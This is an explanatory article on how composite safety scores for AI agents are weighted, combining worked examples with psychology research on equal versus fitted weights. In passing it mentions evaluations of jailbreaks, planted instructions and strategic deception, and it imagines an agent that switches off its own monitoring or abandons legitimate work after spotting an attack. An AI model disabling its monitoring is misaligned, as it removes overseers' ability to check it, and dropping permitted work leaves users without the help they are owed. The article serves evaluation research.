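# Hand-weighted and learned composite safety scores for AI agents: when they agree and when they do not

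## What is a composite safety score, and when do two of them match?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading email, running code or making payments. Companies choosing between agents, and governments deciding what to allow, want to know which ones are safer, but they can't find out from a single test. An agent that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still obey an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page. So evaluators run several tests, add the results into one number called a composite safety score, and rank the agents by it.

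A composite safety score is a weighted sum, so somebody has to decide how much a lie counts relative to a leaked password. The weights can come from a person's judgement (very often that everything should count the same) or from data on which agents later caused harm. Psychologists found decades ago that simple sums often predict about as well as formulas fitted to data. Whether this is also true of AI agents depends on conditions that require some terminology to state.

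### Three invented agents

A signal is one measured behaviour of an agent, expressed as a number. The table gives three signals for three agents, with made-up figures.

| Agent | Harmful requests carried out (%) | Planted instructions ignored (%) | False statements under pressure (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 90 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 75 | 12 |

Adding the raw figures gives A 76, B 113 and C 117. If a high total is good, C wins, although it carries out the most harmful requests and makes the most false statements. The sum mixes columns where a high number is good with columns where it is bad. Orienting the signals fixes this by giving each one the sign that makes higher mean safer. Here, that means flipping the signs of the first and third columns.

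The columns also differ in scale. Ignored instructions range over 30 points and false statements over 9, so ignored instructions would outweigh false statements in any plain sum. Standardising puts the signals on a common scale by subtracting each signal's average across agents, then dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the agents spread around that average. In the first column, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 10 (using the formula that divides by the number of agents minus one). Agent A is 10 points below average, which gives −1, and flipping the sign gives +1. In the third column, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 4.58. Agent B made 4 fewer false statements than average, so it gets +0.87 after the sign is flipped.

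The composite score is then a weighted sum, in which each standardised signal is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The last two columns below use two different sets of weights.

| Agent | Refusing harm | Ignoring planted instructions | Truthfulness | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.22 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
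| C | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.09 | −0.70 | −0.82 |

With equal weights B comes first. With 0.6 on refusing harm, A overtakes B. C is last either way.

Deciding which ranking is right requires a criterion, which is the outcome the score is meant to predict, such as later incidents or the verdict of an expert panel. Suppose the agents' owners count serious incidents per 10,000 tasks over the following year and find 4 for A, 3 for B and 8 for C. A score's validity is its correlation with the criterion, where +1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is no straight-line relation and −1 is a perfect inverse one. After reversing the sign of the incident counts so that higher means fewer incidents, the equal-weights score has a validity of 0.97. Three agents are far too few for this figure to mean much, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

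### Where weights come from

Unit weights, or equal weights, count every signal the same once it is standardised and oriented. Expert weights reflect the judgement of a person or a language model about which signals matter most. Random weights are a useful baseline, because if they produce the same ranking as carefully chosen weights, the careful choice did not affect the ranking. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the invented agents scores of −0.23, 0.76 and −0.53, the same order as equal weights.

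Learned weights are estimated from data. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual criterion values. Logistic regression handles a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether an agent had any incident, by converting the weighted sum into a probability. Latent-trait models need no outside criterion. They assume that an unobserved trait influences all the answers, and they estimate each agent's level of that trait from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

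Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* analysis uses the Rasch model, the simplest latent-trait model. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts, some harmless but alarming in wording and some unsafe. The correct response is to answer the first kind and refuse the second. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct response depends only on the AI model's level of the trait minus the difficulty of the prompt. When every AI model has responded to every prompt, the estimated levels therefore rank the AI models in the same order as a unit-weighted score, the plain count of correct responses.

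Learned weights can fit noise, a risk that hand-set weights avoid. With three agents and three weights to choose, a regression can reproduce the incident counts above exactly, and could do so even if the counts were random. A good fit to the data that produced the weights is therefore weak evidence. The usual safeguard is to test the weights on held-out data, meaning cases not used in the fitting. The Stanford AIMS Lab analysis has 36,450 responses from 81 models, with 80% used for fitting and 20% for testing. It measures success as the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.924 on the fitted responses and 0.899 on the held-out ones, a small drop. The split was over individual responses, though, so the test shows how well the analysis predicts missing responses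 from models already in the data, which is easier than predicting the behaviour of a new model.

Analysts can also reduce the errors caused by scarce data with shrinkage, which pulls fitted weights towards a fixed target. The target may be zero or a set of equal weights. If it is equal weights, enough shrinkage makes the learned weights equal.

### Hand-set weights in current use

Several prominent indexes set their weights by hand. The Risk Index of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, is a plain average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index as launched in late 2025 covers six things:

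- how useful a model is to someone asking biology questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses
- how well it holds up, as an agent, against jailbreaks (attempts to talk it past its safeguards)
- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure gets it to give deliberately false answers
- how far it engages in strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- how often it takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games

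The result runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6. Since each test carries a sixth of the weight, a ten-point improvement in overconfidence on exam questions cancels a ten-point worsening on dangerous biology. Few people would defend that trade-off if someone proposed it directly. Weighting the tests equally can also give unequal weight to the things people worry about. Two of the six tests place the model inside a text-based story, so conduct in fiction makes up a third of the total.

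A newer index deliberately uses unequal weights. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced the Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index draws on five evaluations and averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Including the second rate prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. The average gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, which the firm justifies by the severity of the harms covered. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, among other areas, because the firm considers the correct response there a matter of judgement. Leaving these areas out gives them a weight of zero for now. The Alignment Index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page weights its components equally, so scores of 59, 100 and 68 give OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an overall score of 76, a B.

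For agents specifically, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, built a suite of 496 tasks in which agents work with functioning tools inside a sealed-off computer while something tries to lead them astray. A language model reads the full record of each run and gives up to three marks between 0 and 1. Outcome safety is whether harm was prevented, security awareness whether the agent recognised the threat, and task utility whether it still finished the legitimate work. The weights depend on the kind of task:

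| Kind of task | Outcome safety | Security awareness | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in outside content, contaminated memory, malicious add-ons | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The user's own request is malicious | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No attacker, but an ambiguous or risky request | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Task completion has zero weight for malicious requests because they contain no legitimate work to finish, and threat recognition has zero weight where there is no attacker because there is no separate threat to recognise. Outcome safety has the largest weight because it directly measures whether harm was prevented. Li and colleagues give no similar reason for choosing 0.6 rather than, say, 0.5 or 0.8, and the choice affects how agents score. An agent that never notices a hidden instruction, happens not to follow it and completes its task scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that spots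 the attack and then abandons the whole job, including the legitimate part, scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. A bank might well prefer the second agent. In the experiments, agents with safe outcomes frequently failed to recognise the attack, as in the first case.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether robots and other embodied agents stay within their permissions, recover safely from faults, cope with software upgrades and remain accountable to humans. It combines 18 measurements into four family scores, one for each of these concerns, and combines those into a total, with equal weights by default at both levels. The paper is unusually open that these 22 free weights are "not empirically calibrated". It calls equal weighting a neutral default, but the measurements do not count equally towards the total because the families differ in size. The permissions family has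 three measurements and the accountability family six, so each permissions measurement carries 1/12 of the total and each accountability measurement 1/24.

### Two ways for scores to match

If weights are this arbitrary, it matters whether changing them changes the conclusions. Two scores can "match" in either of two senses.

They may mean that the scores put the agents in the same order. Rank correlation measures this, from −1 for reversed orders to +1 for identical ones. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. In the invented example, one composite ranks the agents B, A, C and the other ranks them A, B, C. Two agents' ranks differ by one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

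They may also mean that the scores predict the criterion equally well. On the invented incident counts, the score with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a validity of 0.97, the same as the equal-weights score. The 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 score wrongly puts A slightly ahead of B. The equal-weights score gets the order right but exaggerates the gap, and the two errors happen to be the same size. The scores therefore match by this second standard but not by the first. A company that wanted the safest agent would buy a different one depending on which score it used, while a regulator who only wanted to keep the worst agent off the market could use either.

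If two scores order the agents identically, they must have the same rank correlation with any criterion. But equally valid scores can still order the agents quite differently, because they can be wrong about different agents.

Qin and colleagues checked for a match of the first kind. They ran four simulated robot planners through 125 household scenarios and computed each planner's total score under three sets of weights: equal, heavier on permissions, and heavier on recovery. The planners ranked in the same order under all three. With equal weights, a planner with an added layer of permission and safety checks scored 0.94, one that picks actions by how feasible they look scored 0.72, one that writes its own control code scored 0.64, and one that pursues task success alone scored 0.58. With half the weight on permissions, they scored 0.96, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.60, respectively.

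The family scores explain much of this stability. The code-writing planner beat the task-only planner on all four. When one agent is at least as safe as another on every signal and safer on at least one, it dominates the other, and no set of positive weights can reverse their order. The top planner failed to dominate only because it trailed on recovery, by at most 0.003. Only the second and third planners had a real trade-off between them, and they would swap places only if accountability had more than six times the weight that permissions and upgrades each had. The choice of weights could therefore hardly change the ranking of these four planners. The check also doesn't test the second kind of match, because the researchers wrote the policy tables that defined correct behaviour in each scenario and didn't use later incidents or outside verdicts.

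Two scores can also agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose the year's incidents had been 5 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C. The equal weights and the random weights from earlier both rank the agents B, A, C, so their rank correlation is +1. The incident record ranks the agents C, A, B, the exact reverse. This could happen if, for example, most of the incidents were deleted files and none of the three signals was related to careless deletion. The two scores would still agree because they are sums of the same three columns.

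## What did psychologists find when they compared expert judgement, fitted formulas and simple sums?

Psychologists were working on how to combine measurements decades before anyone scored AI agents. A parole board, a hospital or a university admissions office has a file of facts and test results on each person and wants to predict one outcome. Someone can read the file and form an overall impression, which psychologists call clinical judgement. The alternative is to apply a fixed rule to the same facts, such as a regression or a plain count, which they call actuarial or mechanical prediction.

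People sometimes cite this research as proof that simple sums work as well as anything. It actually bears on three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Formulas predict better than unaided judgement.
- A formula built to imitate an expert predicts better than the expert does.
- Equal weights predict about as well as weights fitted to data.

Someone choosing weights for a safety score needs to know whether equal weights predict about as well as fitted ones. A study in which a regression beats a psychiatrist doesn't show that they do, because the same regression might beat a plain sum by just as much.

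### Formulas against unaided judgement

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a parole study of 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences. He counted how many of these facts expert opinion regarded as favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but they predicted failure much worse and left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. Burgess's count gave every fact equal weight, and he didn't fit other weights for comparison.

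Wittman's 1941 scale used expert weights instead. It combined 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, giving more weight to the ratings that earlier studies had treated as important. The scale predicted the right outcome category for 81% of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for 45%. Some ratings were highly subjective, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Psychiatrists' impressions were therefore useful inputs, even though the psychiatrists combined them poorly.

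In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula won or tied in all but one, which he scored as a win for the clinicians. That study contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. The book annoyed many clinicians and prompted a long run of further studies.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than expert judges on average. According to Grove and Meehl, who summarised the work before its full publication, it covered 136 studies and 617 separate comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas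 did better in 64 studies, judges did better in 8, and 64 were ties. So formulas were rarely clearly worse than judges, but they were clearly better in slightly less than half of the studies. The eight studies in which judges did better had no field or profession in common, and more training or experience made little difference to how well judges did.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies on jobs and education. The table gives the average validity of each method.

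| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' advantage was large for job performance, but under the strictest correction for overfitting it disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Judges predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students whose achievement correlated 0.74 with faculty ratings and 0.54 with the formula's predictions. Without that sample, the judges' average in the last row would be about 0.38.

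Eight of the 25 formulas were unit-weighted sums, and all eight had higher validity than the experts. In a sample of 270 people, for example, the sum predicted advancement with a validity of 0.37, compared with 0.23 for the experts. These results don't show that a simple sum can match a regression, because each comparison was with experts.

In most of the 136 studies, the judges had all the information that went into the formula and more, and no study gave the formula more information than the judges. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after reading an eight-page personal record, looking at extra test scores and interviewing each student. A formula using only an aptitude test and high school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Grove and Meehl also respond to the usual objection that experts know things the formula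 doesn't. They argue that if the extra information helps, someone can code it and add it to the formula.

That reply is weaker for facts that nobody thought to record in advance. The psychologist Robyn Dawes acknowledged in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that the comparisons he reviewed gave the judge and the formula the same codable information and left out things like a clinician's liking for a patient. An evaluator who reads an agent's logs and finds that it switched off its own monitoring may know something that none of the test scores captured.

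### Models of experts, and random weights

To build a model of an expert, a researcher asks the expert to judge a set of cases and fits a regression that predicts those judgements instead of the outcomes. The weights describe how the expert tends to use each variable, and the researcher then uses the formula in the expert's place. This needs no outcome data, so an AI lab could do it with a panel's overall verdicts on agents before any incidents had happened.

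Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed from several studies that a formula fitted to a person's judgements usually predicts better than the person does. When 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades, the formula fitted to each judge's predictions did better than the judge. The same was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who predicted diagnoses from a questionnaire. Kuncel and colleagues describe the pattern as well established and cite research in which experts' departures from their usual weights added little or nothing of value.

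Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby (1976) gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg reanalysed the data with the ratios rescaled, 72% of the models beat their officers. The exception therefore depended on how Libby's variables were scaled. Scaling matters for safety signals too, because many of them are rates that bunch near 0 or 100%.

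In 1971 Dawes had explained the models' success by saying that they keep an expert's good principles and drop the inconsistency. An admissions officer might weight test scores and past grades sensibly but also get tired, or be swayed by how strong the previous application was. A formula with the officer's average weights removes those errors. If this explanation is right, an expert's weights should be better than weights chosen with no expertise at all. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested that on five sets of predictions:

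- Twenty-nine clinical psychologists predicted whether 861 psychiatric patients would later get a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire.
- Eighty Illinois graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten variables, including test scores, earlier grades and ratings by peers.
- Forty-one graduate students at the University of Oregon made the same predictions about the same 90 people.
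- Oregon's admissions committee rated applicants, and faculty rated the students some years later. The formulas used three variables for 111 students: an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Comparable committee ratings existed for only 23 of them.
- Participants in a laboratory estimated the "value" of ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated from each one's size, shape and greyness.

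They first standardised every variable and gave it the sign that prior knowledge suggested. A computer then drew a random weight for each variable from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, dropping any minus sign. They used the resulting formula to predict every case and correlated the predictions with the criterion. They built 10,000 such formulas for each data set and averaged the correlations. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results.

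For any two variables, this procedure has a 59% chance of giving one at least double the weight of the other. The table gives the average validities.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
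| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did slightly worse than the models of judges for the diagnoses, worse for the ellipses, and better in the other three rows. In his 1972 report, Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong", although he was not quite ready to give up the idea that a model distils an expert's knowledge. The random-weight figures are averages over 10,000 formulas, so a single random set could do much worse. Equal weights beat both the random average and the models of judges in every row. Their advantage over the random average is a mathematical consequence of averaging.

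Some critics attributed Dawes's results to poor judges. He replied that none of the Illinois or Oregon students predicting grades did better than equal weights, and only five of the 29 clinicians did. He also pointed out that those who believed in better judges had had 25 years since Meehl's book to produce them.

Researchers inferred the weights in the models of judges from the judges' overall verdicts, but AgentCanary's designers stated their weights directly, giving outcome safety a weight of 0.6. Wittman's scale also had directly stated weights and easily beat the psychiatrists, but that comparison doesn't show whether equal weights would have done just as well.

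### Equal weights against fitted weights

The table contains three separate comparisons of equal weights with regression, because the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students. Equal weights did better than regression for grades (0.60 against 0.57) and faculty ratings (0.48 against 0.38). They did clearly worse for psychiatric diagnosis, where they accounted for 12% of the variation and regression accounted for 21%.

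Unit weights lost to regression in the largest data set, which had 78 patients for each variable. The students' grades provided only nine cases per variable. In the 1972 report, Dawes attributed the two wins to the regressions having too few observations to produce stable weights. In his 1979 article, he suggested that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable before it does better than unit weights on new data. The result is therefore much more useful to someone with few cases per variable than to someone with many.

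In their review of the wider literature, Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas such as regressions did best against human judges, and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. Raw scores aren't on a common scale, so this isn't a fair test of unit weights. But it does mean that evidence for formulas over judgement can't also be used as evidence for equal weights over fitted ones.

Crime researchers have larger samples. Gottfredson and Snyder (2005), in *The Mathematics of Risk Classification*, used records from a juvenile court in Phoenix, Arizona, to predict which young people would return to court within two years. They built formulas on 1,924 cases and tested them on 7,552 others. A simple count of risk factors, in Burgess's style, had a validity of 0.392, compared with 0.397 for linear regression and 0.368 for logistic regression. The regressions had plenty of data, so a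 shortage of cases can't explain why the count predicted about as well.

The court had to consider more than accuracy. Race predicted reoffending in the data, but Gottfredson and Snyder attribute this to factors associated with race, such as poverty and the amount of police surveillance. They recommend including race while fitting the weights and then removing it from the published scale. If race is left out of the fitting, the other variables can pick up its influence. Regression allows this correction because it estimates a separate effect for each variable, which a plain count does not.

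On a larger sample, simple counts did worse than the best fitted models. *Sacrificing Accuracy for Transparency in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2016) compared Burgess-style counts with statistical and machine learning methods on 40,740 people who left Minnesota prisons between 2006 and 2011. The counts were worse at separating those who reoffended from those who didn't, at classifying people correctly, and at giving accurate probabilities. Equal weights may not fully explain the difference. A Burgess count also reduces each variable to a yes or no, so someone with three earlier convictions can get the same point as someone with thirty. Machine learning methods can also use combinations of variables that no weighted sum captures.

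Election forecasters fit their models to fewer than 25 US presidential elections, and often to no more than 15, as Cuzán and Bundrick (2009) point out in *Predicting presidential elections with equally weighted regressors in Fair's equation*. Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, replaced the fitted weights in nine established models with equal ones. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights gave smaller errors for six of the models, and fitted weights did at least as well for the other three. On average, equal weights reduced the errors by a modest 5% (4% in an earlier draft of the paper).

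Graefe also added up all 27 variables that appear in the nine models, giving each the same weight. This formula missed the final vote share by an average of 1.3 percentage points, an error 29% smaller than that of the best regression model. But it also used many more variables than that model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the equal weights. Ordinary regression couldn't have used all 27 variables, because data from fewer than 25 elections can't determine a unique set of 27 weights.

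Ordinary regression is also a weak baseline when data are this scarce. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point about Graefe's work in a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. Gelman suggested starting from equal weights and adjusting each one to fit the data, typically by perhaps 20%. He expected this to beat both equal weights and ordinary regression but had not tried it. If this shrinkage towards equal weights works as he expects, equal weights beat regression partly because the regression was fitted without shrinkage.

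Remus and Jenicke argued in 1978 that correlation is a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores how much harm different mistakes do, such as rejecting a good applicant or misdiagnosing a patient. Dawes answered that most decisions involve choosing the best few from a group, and that correlation suits this because it reflects how well a formula ranks people. His answer is reasonable for a company choosing among agents, but less convincing for a regulator who wants to keep out the one agent that will cause a disaster, since a formula can rank most agents well and still misplace that one. Burgess's psychiatrists predicted success well and failure badly, and a single accuracy figure would have hidden that difference.

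### What people still supplied

In all of these studies, people chose the variables and usually the signs of the weights too. Only the sizes of the weights were random in Dawes's random formulas. Dawes and Corrigan said the job was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". People are much better at choosing variables than at combining them.

Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease separated doctors' skill at judging individual features from their skill at combining them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

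The sign of a variable's weight is easy to choose when a higher value always moves the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the other variables. For example, a higher score on a questionnaire's paranoia scale makes a diagnosis of psychosis more likely whether the patient's other scores are high or low. A weighted sum can then predict well even if the true rule isn't a sum. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, and a plain sum of the features still had a validity of 0.97.

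Some safety signals don't meet the condition. For example, neither a positive nor a negative weight is right for an overall refusal rate, because it mixes refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones. Splitting it into a separate rate for each, as Artificial Analysis does, fixes this, but only if someone notices the problem.

People also chose the variables when Denver's police department wanted new handgun ammunition in 1974. The police wanted bullets that would stop a person from firing back, and opponents objected to the injuries the proposed bullet would cause. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, asked the policymakers what mattered to them and settled on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal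 ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one that was also less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

Hammond and Adelman had no criterion to show that equal weights were right. A poor choice of weights could do only limited damage, because other bullets dominated all but eight of the candidates, and any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. But the ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting them equally with stopping power in effect gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping power one-third.

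## Why do different weights often give nearly the same ranking?

On average, Dawes's random weights predicted about as well as weights inferred from experts' judgements, even though the random weights used no information about psychosis or graduate school. This is largely because any two sets of positive weights tend to produce similar scores when the signals rise and fall together. A short formula gives the degree of similarity.

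### The correlation between two composites

Applying two sets of weights, w and v, to the same standardised signals gives each agent two scores. The correlation between the two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since both scores have a mean of 0, their covariance is the average of their product across agents.

To get the covariance, multiply the two weighted sums together. This gives one term for every pairing of a signal in one score with a signal in the other. Each term is a weight from w, times a weight from v, times the product of the two signals. Averaging over agents turns the product of two standardised signals into the correlation between them. The covariance is therefore the sum, over all pairings, of the two weights times the correlation. The usual shorthand is w′Rv, where R is the table of correlations between signals, with a 1 wherever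 a signal meets itself. A score's variance, the square of its standard deviation, is its covariance with itself, so the two variances are w′Rw and v′Rv. The correlation between the scores is

w′Rv / √(w′Rw × v′Rv)

This formula depends only on the weights and the correlations among the signals, not on the criterion. Multiplying a whole set of weights by 10 doesn't change the result.

For the three invented agents, refusing harm has a correlation of −0.50 with ignoring planted instructions and 0.65 with truthfulness. Ignoring planted instructions and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.33. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.89 between the composite scores under equal weights and those under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The rank correlation was only 0.5, because with three agents a single swap in the ranking changes it a lot.

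The formula is simpler if every pair of signals has the same correlation, p. We compare equal weights of 1 on k signals with unequal weights that also average 1. The coefficient of variation of the unequal weights, c, is their standard deviation divided by their average.

1. Each signal's covariance with the plain sum is 1 for itself plus p for each of the other k − 1 signals. That comes to 1 − p + kp, or D for short. The plain sum contains k signals, so its variance is kD.
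2. The covariance between the two scores is also kD, because the unequal weights multiply those same covariances and add up to k.
3. The squares of the unequal weights add up to k(1 + c²), which makes the variance of the unequal score k(D + c²(1 − p)).

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

1 / √(1 + c²(1 − p) / (1 − p + kp))

Suppose three of six signals count three times as much as the other three. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, and c is 0.5. If p is 0.3, the numerator is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and the denominator is 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5. The fraction is 0.07, and the correlation is 1/√1.07, or 0.97. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p. Its last column shows the share of pairs that the two scores order differently, which is arccos(r)/π if the scores are normally distributed with correlation r.

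| Correlation between signals | Correlation between scores | Pairs of agents in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| −0.1 | 0.80 | 20% |

Even when two composite scores have a correlation of 0.97, about five of the 66 pairs among 12 agents change order, though most of those pairs will be close together in both rankings. Agreement falls quickly when the signals are negatively correlated with one another, because they cancel in the plain sum and leave little spread between agents. Six signals can't all have correlations below −0.2 with one another, and if every correlation is exactly −0.2, equal weights give every agent the same score. Where real safety signals fall in this range has to be measured.

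More uneven weights also reduce the agreement. With p at 0.3, a score that ignores three of the six signals and weights the others equally still has a correlation of 0.88 with the plain sum. A score that uses only one signal has the lowest correlation, 0.65. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives the general formula for this minimum, which Einhorn and Hogarth derived in 1975. For k signals, the squared correlation can't fall below (1 + (k − 1)p)/k. For two signals that don't correlate negatively, equal weights therefore have a correlation of at least 0.71 with any other positive weights.

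### Why more signals make weights matter less

If p is positive, each signal can be split into a part shared by all the signals and a part of its own. Two sets of weights with the same total give the shared part the same influence, so the scores can differ only through the signals' own parts. Because those parts are unrelated, they partly cancel when summed, while the shared part accumulates. With c at 0.5 and p at 0.3, the correlation between the scores rises from 0.95 for three signals to 0.97 for six and 0.99 for 24.

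The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938. As Wainer (1976) describes it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, almost any combination of variables gives the same prediction if there are enough of them, they are correlated with one another, and some fairly general conditions hold. Wilks was writing about cases with no measured outcome to fit the weights to, as when agents are scored before any incidents have happened.

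Adding signals raises the correlation between the scores only if the signals correlate with each other. When p is 0, the correlation between the scores stays at 0.89 however many signals there are. The weights must also stay reasonably even. If one signal has 60% of the total weight and 23 others share the rest, c is about 2.8, and the correlation with equal weights is 0.77 instead of 0.99. So an index with dozens of tests can still depend heavily on the weight chosen for one of them.

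Real signals are not all equally correlated with one another. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found that a formula similar to the one above, with the average correlation in place of p, still works well if the weights are unrelated to the pattern of correlations. For 20 signals with an average correlation of 0.2 and c² below 0.5, the expected squared correlation between the scores is above 0.92. But if the signals form clusters, particular weights can give a much lower correlation between the scores than the average suggests.

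Suppose four signals measure refusal of harmful requests and four measure resistance to planted instructions, with a correlation of 0.6 between signals in the same family and none between families. The average correlation is then 0.26, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.97 between the equally weighted score and a score whose weights have c at 0.5. If two signals in each family are weighted 1.5 and the other two 0.5, the actual correlation is 0.98. If all four refusal signals are weighted 1.5 and all four planted-instruction signals 0.5, it is 0.89, the same as for eight unrelated signals. Somebody who thinks one kind of danger matters more will usually raise the weights of a whole family, which is where the choice of weights has the most effect.

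### Wainer's bound and its correction

Wainer wanted to show that equal weights do nearly as well as the best possible weights, even with few predictors. He required that every predictor be oriented so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and that the predictors correlate positively with one another. He thought anyone building a prediction formula would accept both conditions, and he advised leaving out any predictor whose direction is unknown.

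Wainer's argument starts with one standardised predictor. If its best weight is b and someone uses a instead, the share of the criterion's variance that the formula explains falls by (b − a)². For example, a predictor with a best weight of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance, and using 0.8 lowers that by only 1 percentage point, because the error of 0.1 is squared. For several uncorrelated predictors, the losses add up. Wainer assumed that the best weights were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and that someone replaced them all with 0.5. He put the average loss below 1/96 per predictor, which would be about 2% of the variance for two predictors.

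That figure is too low. In the printed proof, Wainer adds up the squared errors across the interval but doesn't divide by the interval's width of 0.5. Dividing by it doubles the average loss to 1/48 per predictor, or about 4% of the variance for two. James Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978, though McClelland's report of the same year still gives the loss for two predictors as 2.1%.

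Rozeboom found a more serious problem, that Wainer's assumptions can't all hold for more than three predictors. When predictors are uncorrelated, the share of variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which can't exceed 100%. Predictors whose weights average 0.5 explain at least 25% of the variance each, on average. Four with equal weights would explain all of it, and any variation among the weights would push the total over 100%. So the theorem doesn't apply to an index with six or 18 tests.

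For three predictors the corrected loss is still modest, about 6 percentage points out of the 81 that the best weights explain. Wainer added that the same bound applies to any interval of the same width, which is true in percentage points. But if the best weights are spread between 0 and 0.5, the same loss is a quarter of what the predictors explain.

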